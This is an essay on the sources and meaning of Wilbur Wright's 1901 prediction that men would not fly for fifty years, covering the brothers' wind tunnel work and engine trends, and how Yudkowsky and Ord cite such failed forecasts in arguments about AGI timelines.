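# Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" prediction and the unpredictability of breakthroughs

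## What Wilbur Wright said, and how we know it

Wilbur and Orville Wright were bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio. On 17 December 1903, on the coast of North Carolina, they made the first sustained and controlled flights in a powered aeroplane. Five years later, at a banquet in Paris, Wilbur said that in 1901, two years and four months before those flights, he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

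People now repeat the remark mostly in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Much of that debate is about timelines, or forecasts of when a technology will arrive, given as a date, a range or a set of probabilities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2017 essay, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), both cite Wilbur as someone who was as close to a technology as anyone could be and still misjudged when it would arrive. The first question is whether he made the prediction at all, and in what words.

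### Three recollections

The earliest version comes from Paris. The Aéro-Club de France gave the banquet on 5 November 1908, with the French minister of public works presiding, according to the day-by-day chronology in Renstrom (2003), *Wilbur & Orville Wright*. Wilbur had been flying near Le Mans since August, and he received two gold medals and a prize of 5,000 francs at the banquet. He disliked making speeches. Six weeks earlier, when another club asked him for a few words, he had answered that the only talking bird he knew of was the parrot, and it couldn't fly very high.

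In the English text in *Predictions*, an online collection from Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur confesses that in 1901 he told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". He says they were making flights two years later, and that this proof of his "inability as a prophet" shocked him so much that he gave up prediction altogether. Yet the collection also quotes him saying of aviation's future, in the same speech, that "we see enough already to be certain that it will be magnificent". His tone is light, as if to entertain a friendly audience.

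Ord quotes a slightly different text in a footnote, which Michael Aird (2020) reproduces in *Failures in technology forecasting?*. In this version, Wilbur first says that scarcely ten years before, nearly all hope of flying had gone and even the most convinced had begun to doubt, then gives himself as an example. The two texts differ in small ways ("we ourselves were making" against "we were making"), as two translations of one original might, and neither shows whether it comes from a French report or an English script. Both give the same year, brother and number, but it would be unwise to rely on nuances of the English wording.

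Wilbur told the story again some years later, at more length and without the joke. He recalled that when the brothers left their camp near Kitty Hawk in 1901, they doubted they would ever resume their experiments. They had broken the distance record for gliding, and their friend Octave Chanute, a civil engineer and the leading American authority on flight, had assured them that nobody had done better. But when they compared the time and money they had spent with how far they still had to go, "we considered our experiments a failure". He said he then predicted that men would fly some day, but that "it would not be within our lifetime".

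*Not within a Thousand Years*, a page on a Mississippi State University website about invention, prints this passage without saying where or when Wilbur gave it. The magazine *Flying* dates the recollection to "a decade later", which would be about 1911 and fits the period of the brothers' patent litigation. According to Renstrom, Wilbur gave depositions in September 1911 and testified at length from 14 February to 2 March 1912, both times in the Wright Company's suit against the rival builder Glenn Curtiss. The passage probably comes from this suit, but that is a guess, because Wilbur also gave evidence in three other American cases in the first months of 1912. If it is right, the setting matters a little, because a patent holder gains from showing how hopeless a problem looked before he solved it.

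Orville remembered a stronger statement, that Wilbur said on the journey home that man would not fly within a thousand years. Biographical accounts that draw on Orville use this wording, which has become at least as famous as the fifty years. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives both versions, with "within our lifetime" as Wilbur's prediction and the thousand years as Orville's recollection of it. *Not within a Thousand Years* compares the growth of the phrase to that of the fish that got away.

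In one later account, Wilbur predicted a thousand years on the way home and afterwards reduced the figure to fifty. This would reconcile the numbers and could be true, but each brother reports only one prediction, and the account looks more like an attempt to make their versions agree than like further evidence.

Wilbur's own two versions, "not for fifty years" and "not within our lifetime", are nearly the same forecast. In August 1901 he was 34, and Orville had turned 30 the day before they left camp, so they would have been 84 and 80 in 1951. (Wilbur died in 1912 and Orville in January 1948, so neither lived to that date.) A thousand years amounts to "never", but in his later account Wilbur still expected people to fly eventually.

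### What survives from 1901

All of these accounts are recollections, the earliest from seven years after the event. None traces the prediction to a document written in 1901. The papers from those weeks give some sense of the brothers' mood, but they don't include a predicted number of years.

Wilbur's diary entries from the camp concern the glider, which was harder to manage than he had expected and produced far too little lift. The brothers left on 20 August and reached Dayton on the 22nd. Their sister Katharine wrote to their father that they had little to say about flying and talked mainly about how disagreeable one of their companions in camp had been. Her letter is the closest thing to a witness account from those days, but it fits equally well whether the brothers were discouraged or tired.

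Chanute knew that the brothers were discouraged and urged them to go on. On 29 August he wrote to ask Wilbur to address the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago, and Wilbur accepted on 2 September. According to the Centennial Commission's account, the brothers were almost ready to abandon aeronautics at this point, and Katharine persuaded Wilbur to take the invitation.

He gave the lecture on 18 September, less than a month after coming home. If he had settled on the view that flight was fifty years away, the lecture was an obvious occasion to say so, but he did not. In Wright (1901), *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, the printed text of the lecture, he treats balancing and steering as the great unsolved difficulty and says that once it is solved, the age of flying machines will have arrived. He gives no date, and nothing in the text suggests that he had just given up on seeing flight in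 his lifetime. But he was addressing engineers at the invitation of their president, so he had reasons to sound more hopeful than he did on the train.

The lecture is closer in tone to what Wilbur had written a year earlier. *What Dreams We Have*, a National Park Service history of the brothers in Dayton, quotes his May 1900 letter telling Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". That September he assured his father that he could get well beyond all previous workers, even if complete success did not come at once. So the pessimism of August 1901, if the recollections are sound, only briefly interrupted a fairly steady confidence. By 6 October the brothers were testing small model wings on a bicycle, and they spent the rest of the autumn on wind tunnel experiments.

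### Was it a forecast?

Aird's essay is the most careful assessment of the remark as evidence. He agrees with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude, but points out that their source is Wilbur's own later account of what he had said. Wilbur may have been recalling a sincere forecast that failed, but Aird offers three other explanations. Wilbur may have made the story up because it makes the achievement sound more remarkable. His memory may have distorted or embellished what he said. Or he may have said it in frustration or as hyperbole, without meaning it as a prediction.

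A commenter on the essay objected that this was speculation, and that Aird had no evidence for reading the story differently from Ord and Yudkowsky. The objection is fair up to a point, since Aird relies only on the 1908 speech, but the other versions let us say a little more.

Wilbur seems unlikely to have invented the story outright. He told it in public while Orville was alive to contradict him, and Orville later told a more extreme version. Wilbur also repeated the substance in the later account, and gave reasons. These accounts don't independently confirm each other, because the brothers lived and worked together and had years to settle on a shared story. Wilbur also had a motive each time he told it. In the speech, admitting that he had once doubted too flattered an audience that included former doubters, and testimony about early despair would have helped a patent claim. Five days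 after the banquet, in Wright (1908), *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he wrote that the French seemed to be making up for "former abuse". Still, the simplest reading of three broadly similar recollections is that Wilbur said something of the kind.

Embellishment is much harder to dismiss, because something like it clearly happened. The wait grew from a lifetime in Wilbur's versions to a thousand years in Orville's. This is mainly a reason to doubt the thousand years. The speech is the earliest version and gives the shortest wait, which is some reason to prefer it, but seven years is long enough for a vague "not in our time" to become a round number. Wilbur could also have chosen fifty because it sounded good next to the two years that followed. The later account supports real pessimism in August 1901 but not the fifty-year figure.

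The remaining explanation is that Wilbur spoke out of frustration, which would fit a long trip home after a bad season. *Flying* describes the thousand-year remark as exasperation, and it is hard to read it any other way. The brothers also started a new series of experiments within seven weeks, which people don't usually do if they sincerely expect to die before the problem is solved. But Wilbur's later account describes something more deliberate than an outburst. He weighed what they had spent, the progress they had made and the distance remaining, and he called the result a prediction. He also said they doubted they would resume, so the belief, or the mood, briefly came close to ending the work.

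These readings are compatible. Most plausibly, Wilbur was seriously discouraged, thought for some days or weeks that he would not live to see powered flight, and said so in words that nobody wrote down. His remark was still a forecast, but it is a poor guide to what he would have said when he was calmer, as he was by the middle of September.

Aird adds that even if the prediction was sincere, it may have little bearing on how far to trust experts' public forecasts, because Wilbur made it briefly, only once in many years of work on the subject, and did not publish it. This seems right about the care that went into the remark, since an expert who answers a survey or writes an article has at least had the chance to think twice. But a man talking to his brother has no reputation to protect and nobody to impress. The private remark is therefore good evidence of what the best-placed person believed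 at one moment, but weak evidence of how well experts forecast when they try.

### "Not for fifty years" and "fifty years away"

According to both English texts of the speech, Wilbur said men would not fly *for* fifty years. This is a lower-bound forecast, meaning a forecast that something will not happen before a given date. His later "not within our lifetime" has the same form. A point estimate gives one expected date or waiting time, as in "flight is fifty years away". People switch between the two in conversation without noticing, but they are different claims.

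Suppose a forecaster in 1901 gives 1951 as a point estimate, meaning that flight is as likely to come before that date as after it. Half of the probability then lies before 1951, and the forecaster can consistently put one chance in twenty on flight within five years. Another forecaster says "not before 1951" and is 95% sure of it. That leaves one chance in twenty for the entire half-century, and very little of it for the first five years. When the brothers fly in 1903, the point estimate looks bad, but the first forecaster may have allowed for flight that early. The lower bound has failed, and the second forecaster had given almost no weight to what happened. The lower bound is the safer statement if flight comes late. Had nobody flown until 2100, it would have been correct, and the point estimate would have been wrong by about 150 years.

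Yudkowsky paraphrases Wilbur as telling his brother that flight was fifty years away, which turns the original lower bound into a point estimate. Ord keeps the lower bound, writing that Wilbur predicted flight was "at least fifty years away". Ord's wording is more accurate, and it makes the mistake more serious because flight came within the period Wilbur had ruled out.

All of this assumes that Wilbur thought his prediction was fairly likely to be right, but he never said how likely. It also assumes that he meant "fifty years" as a numerical estimate. If he only meant "not in our time", we can't divide fifty years by the two and a third that passed and conclude that he was wrong by a factor of twenty.

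## What changed between 1901 and 1903, and whether it could have been foreseen

Wilbur was discouraged in August 1901 because that summer's glider produced too little lift, the same fault he and Orville had designed it to fix. Their first full-size glider, in 1900, had carried a man only in winds of about 25 miles an hour, with the wings tilted nearly 20 degrees to the wind. They had calculated that 21 miles an hour and 3 degrees would be enough. In his Chicago lecture, Wilbur listed three possible reasons: the wings were too flat, the cloth leaked air, or the published tables of air pressure were wrong. For 1901 the brothers gave the wings a deeper curve, to match the tables, and nearly doubled their area, but the lift was still far less than they had calculated.

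### The missing lift

Lift is the upward force that moving air exerts on a wing. Engineers around 1900 calculated it with an equation that NASA sets out on its teaching pages about the Wrights:

L = k × S × V² × C

- L is the lift, in pounds.
- k is Smeaton's coefficient, the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air face-on at one mile per hour.
- S is the area of the wings, in square feet.
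- V is the speed of the air past the wings, in miles per hour.
- C is the lift coefficient, which is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the wind. It depends on the wing's shape and on the angle at which it meets the air.

The brothers took C from the tables of Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer. They used 0.005 for k, as Lilienthal had. This was the oldest published value, and NASA notes that others were as low as 0.0027.

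The brothers designed the 1901 glider, which weighed about 100 pounds, to lift itself and a 150-pound pilot in a 15 mph wind with the wings at 5 degrees. *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina* (East, 1961) gives the wing area as 290 square feet. The force on a flat plate of that size would be 0.005 × 290 × 15², or about 326 pounds, so the brothers needed a lift coefficient (C) of about 0.77 to get 250 pounds of lift. But the glider could barely lift its own weight in such a wind, even at a much steeper angle. NASA reports that the brothers concluded from their measurements that they were getting about a third of the calculated lift, which would be roughly 83 pounds instead of 250.

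Part of the error was in k. The brothers' flight data pointed to a value near 0.0033, very close to the modern one. With that figure, the force on the flat plate drops to 215 pounds and the predicted lift to 165. This correction removes a third of the prediction and explains about half of the shortfall. The remaining gap, from 165 pounds to 83, implies that C was about 0.39, half of what the brothers had assumed. According to NASA, Lilienthal's table was correct for his own wings, which were short with an elliptical outline, but the brothers had applied it to long, thin, rectangular ones.

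A century later, Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues (2002), in *An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider*, put a full-size reproduction in a wind tunnel. They estimated that it needed about 20 mph to fly with a pilot, even with the wings at 21 degrees. So the glider would not have carried a man at any angle in the 15 mph wind the brothers had planned for.

The brothers also had trouble steering. They balanced the glider by warping, or twisting, the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. They were pleased with warping in 1900, when they mostly flew the machine as a kite, but in free flight in 1901 the glider sometimes turned the opposite way from what they intended. The steeper wing met more resistance and slowed down, which reduced its lift, so the side that should have risen sank. Kochersberger and colleagues found the same reversal when they simulated the glider's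 motion from their tunnel data.

Chanute told the brothers that poor construction was not to blame. That left the data as the possible cause, and every other designer had relied on the same kind of data. In The Century magazine in September 1908, the brothers wrote that everyone had been "simply groping in the dark". Wilbur had believed that others had already worked out how to build wings and that only control remained. He could no longer rely on either belief, so it is understandable that he thought the problem might outlast him.

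### From the wind tunnel to the flight

That autumn the brothers first tested Lilienthal's figures with a bicycle. They fixed a small model wing and a flat plate to a spare wheel, mounted it on the handlebars, and rode through Dayton to make a wind. If the figures held for their wing, its lift would balance the drag of the plate at a predictable angle. The wing produced much less lift than the figures predicted. But they couldn't control the conditions well in the street, so they built a wind tunnel in their shop.

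The wind tunnel was a wooden box six feet long and 16 inches square inside, with a fan that drove air through it at about 25 miles an hour. A balance in the airstream compared the lift of a model wing with the force on a flat plate in the same wind. This ratio is the lift coefficient, C, so the brothers could now measure it without knowing k or the exact speed of the air. A second balance measured drag. They cut and hammered the model wings from thin sheet steel.

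East says the brothers tested more than 200 wing shapes in about two months. NASA puts the number between 100 and 200, and the brothers themselves described systematic measurements of nearly 50, taken at every 2½ degrees from 0 to 45. The counts probably differ because some include quick preliminary trials. Even the smallest implies about 900 lift readings.

Some results contradicted everything in print. For example, a square plate gave more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45. The brothers nearly distrusted their instruments, so they checked the result with a weather vane made of two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. If their table was right, the vane could not point steadily into the wind, because any small swing would increase the pressure on the plate that was already pushing it round. The vane did swing away, and settled about where the table implied.

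The tests also showed how much the proportions of a wing matter. The brothers made the 1902 glider's wingspan about six times its depth from front to back, instead of three times, with hardly any increase in area. That September and October they made nearly 1,000 glides, the longest covering 622½ feet.

The 1902 glider had a tail of two fixed upright fins, which the brothers had added to stop the wrong-way turns. Sometimes the fins made things worse. The glider tipped and slid sideways, and the air striking the fins turned it further until it hit the sand. Orville, lying awake one night, thought of replacing the fins with a movable rudder. When he explained this the next morning, Wilbur agreed and proposed connecting the rudder to the warping wires, so that one movement by the pilot would both turn the rudder and warp the wings. The brothers had the essentials of their control system within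 a few hours of Orville's idea.

They then needed an engine, but no manufacturer they asked could supply one that gave 8 or 9 horsepower and weighed no more than 180 pounds. In December 1902 they began building their own with their mechanic, Charles Taylor. It broke during testing. The rebuilt engine gave about 12 horsepower once warm, and the whole power plant weighed a little over 200 pounds.

The propellers took longer to understand. The brothers had expected to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but found that ship designers had only rules of thumb. They treated the propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, which let them use their wind tunnel data, and argued over the details for months. Their finished propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed. With propellers only as efficient as those earlier ones,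 they would have needed about 16 horsepower for the same result.

In August 1901 Wilbur based his estimate on the time and money already spent, which is reasonable if the pace of work stays the same. But the brothers, who had tried two sets of wings in two summers at Kitty Hawk, with a few alterations to the second, then tried a hundred or more in two months in Dayton. The part of the problem that had seemed to need decades of work mostly needed good measurements, which they made before Christmas.

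The tunnel left some problems unsolved, but none of them took decades to fix. Control took another season, and even after the flights of December 1903 the machine sometimes tipped over in a turn, a fault the brothers did not fully cure until September 1905.

### What other people expected

Chanute was in the camp from 4 to 11 August 1901, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's chronology, and saw some of the glides that discouraged Wilbur. He assured the brothers that nobody had done better, either in control or in the weight carried per horsepower. That was true of earlier gliders, but Wilbur was comparing theirs with a machine that could fly, and it did fall short of that. Chanute also argued that if the brothers stopped, it might be a long time before anyone else came as near to understanding the problem.

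This was a better judgement of the brothers' position than Wilbur's, but Chanute did not name a date. When he introduced Wilbur in Chicago that September, he expressed only "some hope" that people would eventually fly, "for some limited purposes at least". He became more definite only when he saw the powered machine. On 23 November 1903, 24 days before it flew, he called it the most promising attempt at flight yet made.

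People further from the work were more pessimistic. Simon Newcomb, probably the most famous American astronomer of the time, wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's*, September 1901) that the answer depended first on whether people would make "the requisite scientific discoveries". He expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect (Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009, reprints the passage). After Newcomb's death, *Scientific American* recalled his view that "mere ingenious advances" with existing means would be in vain. By then a pilot had flown from St. Louis to New York, and the magazine pointed out that his machine had needed no new force or material.

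Newcomb returned to the subject on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the first flights. He reasoned that speed alone holds an aeroplane up, and asked how the pilot could ever stop. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes his conclusion that a machine that stops "falls a dead mass". The brothers had already answered this by landing a glider with no engine about a thousand times. Wilbur had written to his father in 1900 that, once a machine was under proper control, a failed motor would mean only a slow descent and a safe landing. Newcomb's objection was sensible for someone who did not know about the gliding.

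In December 1901, as the Wright brothers were just finishing their wind tunnel tests, the US Navy's chief engineer, George Melville, wrote in the *North American Review* that confident prophecies of success were unwarranted, if not absurd. The physicist Lord Kelvin had declined to join Britain's Aeronautical Society in 1896, explaining that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning.

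The most quoted forecast comes from a *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903, which mocked the failure of a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. As quoted by IFLScience, the editorial supposed that nature needed perhaps a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, and ten thousand for a bird with none. At that rate, mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The figure is plainly sarcastic, but the underlying judgement seems to have been sincere. When Langley failed again in December, the paper urged him to give up and find more useful employment. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) dates that second editorial to a week before the Wrights flew.

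These statements are real, but many that circulate beside them may not be. Aird noticed that Ord gives no examples for his "staggering list" of eminent doubters, and that the list Yudkowsky links to gives no sources. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* Aird searched for the first and last quotations on that list. He found support for the first, but only pages that repeated the last without a source. He checked only two quotations, but the original texts do tend to be milder than the retellings. Newcomb thought that flight needed new discoveries, and Melville objected to confidence about flight, which is different from calling it impossible.

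The lists also leave out the eminent people who expected flight, and a reader in 1901 could have found a respectable authority for almost any view. After his unmanned steam-powered models flew in 1896, Langley wrote that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened" (republished by the Library of America, 2013). John Lienhard of the University of Houston looked through an aeronautical journal of the period and found it full of urgent activity, though it did not cover the Wrights' work.

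### Could the engine have given the date?

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, argues that someone tracking the power-to-weight ratio of engines could have forecast flight quite well. Birds show what ratio is enough, so once engines came near the ratio of bird muscle, a flying machine should have been possible in principle, and working out the remaining details should have taken only a few years.

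Kokotajlo says he had this hunch before he looked at any data. He then found that the Wrights' engine had a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle, and hired a research assistant to collect figures for other engines. On his graph, the ratio climbs through the nineteenth century and reaches the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. The data are rough, because many of the steam figures include the weight of the whole locomotive and the muscle figure comes from one species, although Kokotajlo thinks that doubling or halving the muscle figure would change little.

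He had heard the usual story that the Wrights succeeded through insight and experiment. He accepts that this decided who flew first, but not "which decade flight was invented in". He argues that power can make up for poor design, so with a good enough engine, somebody with worse wings and propellers would have got into the air eventually. He also rejects the kind of reasoning the *New York Times* used, because the time evolution takes to produce a complicated bird is a poor guide to how long people will need to build something simpler that also flies.

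Others had named Kokotajlo's variable before the Wrights flew. This matters because he knew when they flew when he chose it, and he could have dropped the example if the engines had not fitted. According to *The Dominion of the Air*, an old popular history of aeronautics, Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, held in the early 1890s that flight required a motor with at least as much power for its weight as a bird. Chanute described the trend itself in September 1901. He told the Chicago engineers that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that steam engines now weighed 10 and gas engines 12½ to 15. This was his main reason for hope, and it is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that such signs can be read only in hindsight.

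Neither of them had a reliable way to turn the ratio into a date. Chanute's steam figures imply that weight per horsepower halved about every six years. The Wrights asked manufacturers for 20 pounds per horsepower, and if the trend had held, steam engines would have reached that point by about 1895, eight years before the Wrights flew. Maxim's figures for birds suggest 1886, which is seventeen years too early. He estimated that a goose carries about 150 pounds per horsepower, so a machine as efficient as a goose could have flown with the marine engine of 1886 and had 90 pounds per horsepower left for everything else. The Wrights' machine carried about 750 pounds on 12 horsepower, or 62 pounds per horsepower. How much power a designer needed depended on how good the rest of the design was, and nobody knew that before the wind tunnel tests.

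Langley's failure is the best evidence that the engine was not enough. His 1903 machine had an engine of about 52 horsepower, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights', that weighed about the same. The machine went into the Potomac River in October and again in December. Orville wrote that Langley's attempts had not worried the brothers, because nobody could build a successful machine from the data in Langley's published works. Glenn Curtiss got the machine off the water years later, during his patent fight with the Wrights, but he had redesigned it, and Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* says it "barely" flew. Maxim had the same problem in the 1890s. Wilbur told the Chicago engineers about an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, that had enough power to lift itself but failed because its builder could not balance and steer it.

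This fits what Wilbur had believed from the start. "It is possible to fly without motors, but not without knowledge & skill," he wrote to Chanute in May 1900. That autumn he told his father that the motor problem would be quickly solved once a machine was under control. He was roughly right. The engine took the brothers a few months, and it was heavier for its power than the best engines Chanute had described two years before.

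Kokotajlo could accept nearly all of this. His claim is about the decade, and the trend alone is enough for a forecast good to within ten or twenty years. He could add that Wilbur was able to treat the motor as a minor problem in 1900 only because engines had improved so much since the 1880s. Langley's failure also partly supports his claim, because two teams working separately had full-size powered machines ready in the same autumn, which would be a strange coincidence if the timing had depended only on the Wrights' insight. This reading seems right to me, though flight is only one example. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and would like to see whether other inventions with a model in nature followed the same pattern.

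A forecast that loose could not have settled whether flight would come in 1903 or 1913, but it would have cast doubt on "not for fifty years." It would also have been hard to keep believing. The brothers recalled that for a time between 1885 and 1900, hopes were high that the age of flying was at hand. Then Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, a machine built at the French government's expense failed, and Lilienthal and the English experimenter Percy Pilcher were killed in their gliders. Someone who had concluded from the engines in 1895 that flight was close would have had six years of bad news by August 1901, and more than two years still to wait.

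## The argument that Yudkowsky and Ord draw from the remark

Yudkowsky thinks the confusion before 1903 was not unusual, and that people can rarely tell how near a new technology is. His 2017 essay uses Wilbur's remark against people who said AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on its safety. He wrote that, in practice, they were planning to wait for some future event that would show everyone AGI was close, and he argued that no such event would come.

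### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky doubts that people who say "fifty years" usually have a model of how a field will progress. He thinks they mostly say it because they do not see how to do the thing. He noticed that heads of AI laboratories who called AGI distant tended to give the same reasons: they did not know how to build it, their present systems took enormous effort to get working, and those systems still lacked common sense. These reasons could all be true and still be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because tools improve. He estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

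Yudkowsky describes a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60%, and within a few months somebody reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that people who can't say what is impossible in two years have no model they can use to judge what is impossible in ten. This is a bit unfair to the panel, because he had asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, and finding that boundary is much harder than being confident about something far beyond it.

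The next step in the argument is that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether success is fifty years away, two years away, or has already happened and the news hasn't arrived. Yudkowsky concedes that people who said "decades" were sometimes right, since flight really was decades away for a long time. But he objects that they would have said the same thing if it were close, so a listener could not tell whether it was.

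A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose you give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and then ask the experts. If experts say "decades away" 95% of the time when that is true, and 50% of the time when AGI is less than ten years off, hearing them say it should lower your estimate to about 12%. If they say it 95% of the time in both cases, your estimate should stay at 20%. Yudkowsky believes the real situation is close to the one where both figures are 95%.

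Outsiders are in a worse position to predict a breakthrough. Its date depends on the people with the best ideas, while most researchers have average knowledge and judge how far off it is by what they personally know how to do. Three months before Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942, Fermi could see how to do it, but most other physicists could not because they did not know what he knew. Yudkowsky reasons that if the Wrights and Fermi were wrong two or three years beforehand, everyone else had even less chance of being right.

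Yudkowsky concludes that a confident long timeline is weak evidence that AGI is far away, and that it is a mistake to wait for a sign everyone agrees on. To explain why no such agreement will come, he describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is approaching, but none that will let people act on it without fear of looking foolish. He also warns against hindsight bias, which makes past events seem more predictable than they were at the time, since historians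 pick out the signs that turned out to matter.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments, which he borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, doesn't depend on forecasting. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. In the same way, a long timeline for AI is a poor reason to do nothing, even if it is correct.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the main point in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is a long way off. They use the less reliable, thousand-year version of Wilbur's prediction there.

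### Ord's narrower claim

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses the same historical cases for a more modest purpose. He accepts that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we have a reason to be sceptical of it, but he denies that the reason is strong enough for us to "bet our lives against it". He also points out that scientists have often said a technology was imminent when it took decades longer or never came. He claims that a technology can easily arrive earlier than experts predict, not that it usually does.

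Ord also relies on expert forecasts elsewhere in the book. His estimate of the risk from AI starts from what he takes to be the experts' overall view, that there is roughly a one in two chance of AI outperforming people at almost every task within the coming century. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks that confident predictions about timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, and that nobody has shown they can make such predictions for AGI.

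Someone who thinks experts are right about technology nine times out of ten could still agree with Ord, because a one-in-ten chance of being caught unprepared is large when the stakes are this high. That person would have to reject most of what Yudkowsky says about long timelines, although both men recommend starting work now.

### Rutherford and Fermi

Yudkowsky and Ord support Wilbur's story with two others from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons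 for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. Ord dates this to "the very next morning". ANS's *Anniversary*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, also gives 12 September, but puts the crossing in the afternoon. The exact date is disputed.

Rutherford's remark was more careful than it sounds. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him limiting the claim to present means and "our present knowledge". So few protons hit a nucleus that the method consumed far more energy than it released. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, calls the remark perfectly reasonable in that context. But in a passage that Szilard's editors reprint, Rutherford went further and said that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale.

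Rutherford may not have meant the remark. The historian John Jenkin has argued that he foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the prospect. Consistent with this, Rutherford said publicly in 1916 that he hoped nobody would release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. But Badash and colleagues also report that he told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry, because if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He had little apparent reason to mislead a friend about that. Ord replies that if Rutherford was hiding something, the public still could not trust what he said. Aird accepts this only for subjects where experts have a motive to hide what they think.

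Aird also objects in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that Szilard's idea coming so soon after Rutherford's dismissal is less of a coincidence, because the dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a way round it. A commenter answered that this strengthens the case, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his own scepticism to set off the discovery. Aird mostly conceded this.

Szilard did not yet have a reactor. The historian Alex Wellerstein, writing on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, found that the resulting patent relied on particles nobody had observed, such as pairs of neutrons bound together, and on an element that Szilard could not name. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the scheme before the discovery of fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. The first chain reaction came on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

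Szilard's loss of confidence is a better example than Rutherford's, although neither Yudkowsky nor Ord uses it in the passages about Wilbur. Szilard had thought about chain reactions longer than anyone else, but after five years he had tested his last promising element, indium, without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, and asked to withdraw it because he could not make the process work. Within weeks he learned that Otto Hahn in Germany had found what Szilard needed that same month by splitting uranium, and on 26 January he cancelled the request by telegram. This episode is documented in dated letters, whereas Wilbur's prediction is not. Szilard named no number of years, so it isn't a failed timeline, but it is good evidence that even the best-placed person can lose hope just before success.

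The exchange with Fermi took place a few weeks later. Szilard wanted physicists to keep chain reactions secret from Germany and sent the message to Fermi through their colleague Isidor Rabi. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". This is again one man's recollection, which Szilard recorded on tape some twenty years later.

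Yudkowsky writes that Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible. The arithmetic is correct, but Fermi's figure sounds much less foolish as one chance in ten. Aird suggests that Fermi may have been well calibrated, meaning that things he gave 10% happened about one time in ten, and that this was simply one of those times. Nobody can tell from a single answer. Fermi was also estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, and he gave no date. (Yudkowsky believes that Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but he admits that he did not keep the source.)

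In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another page of the book's companion, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument lay behind the ten percent. They suspect that the idea just felt crazy to Fermi, and they dismiss later attempts to justify his answer because people can always find plausible arguments against something true. Their criticism relies too heavily on the outcome, since things with a 10% chance do happen. Their question is still fair, because there was an argument for a higher figure. When Szilard heard about fission, he reasoned that the fragments would be too heavy for their charge and so had to give off neutrons. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in an afternoon. That same month Fermi changed his position enough to accept a delay in publishing the results.

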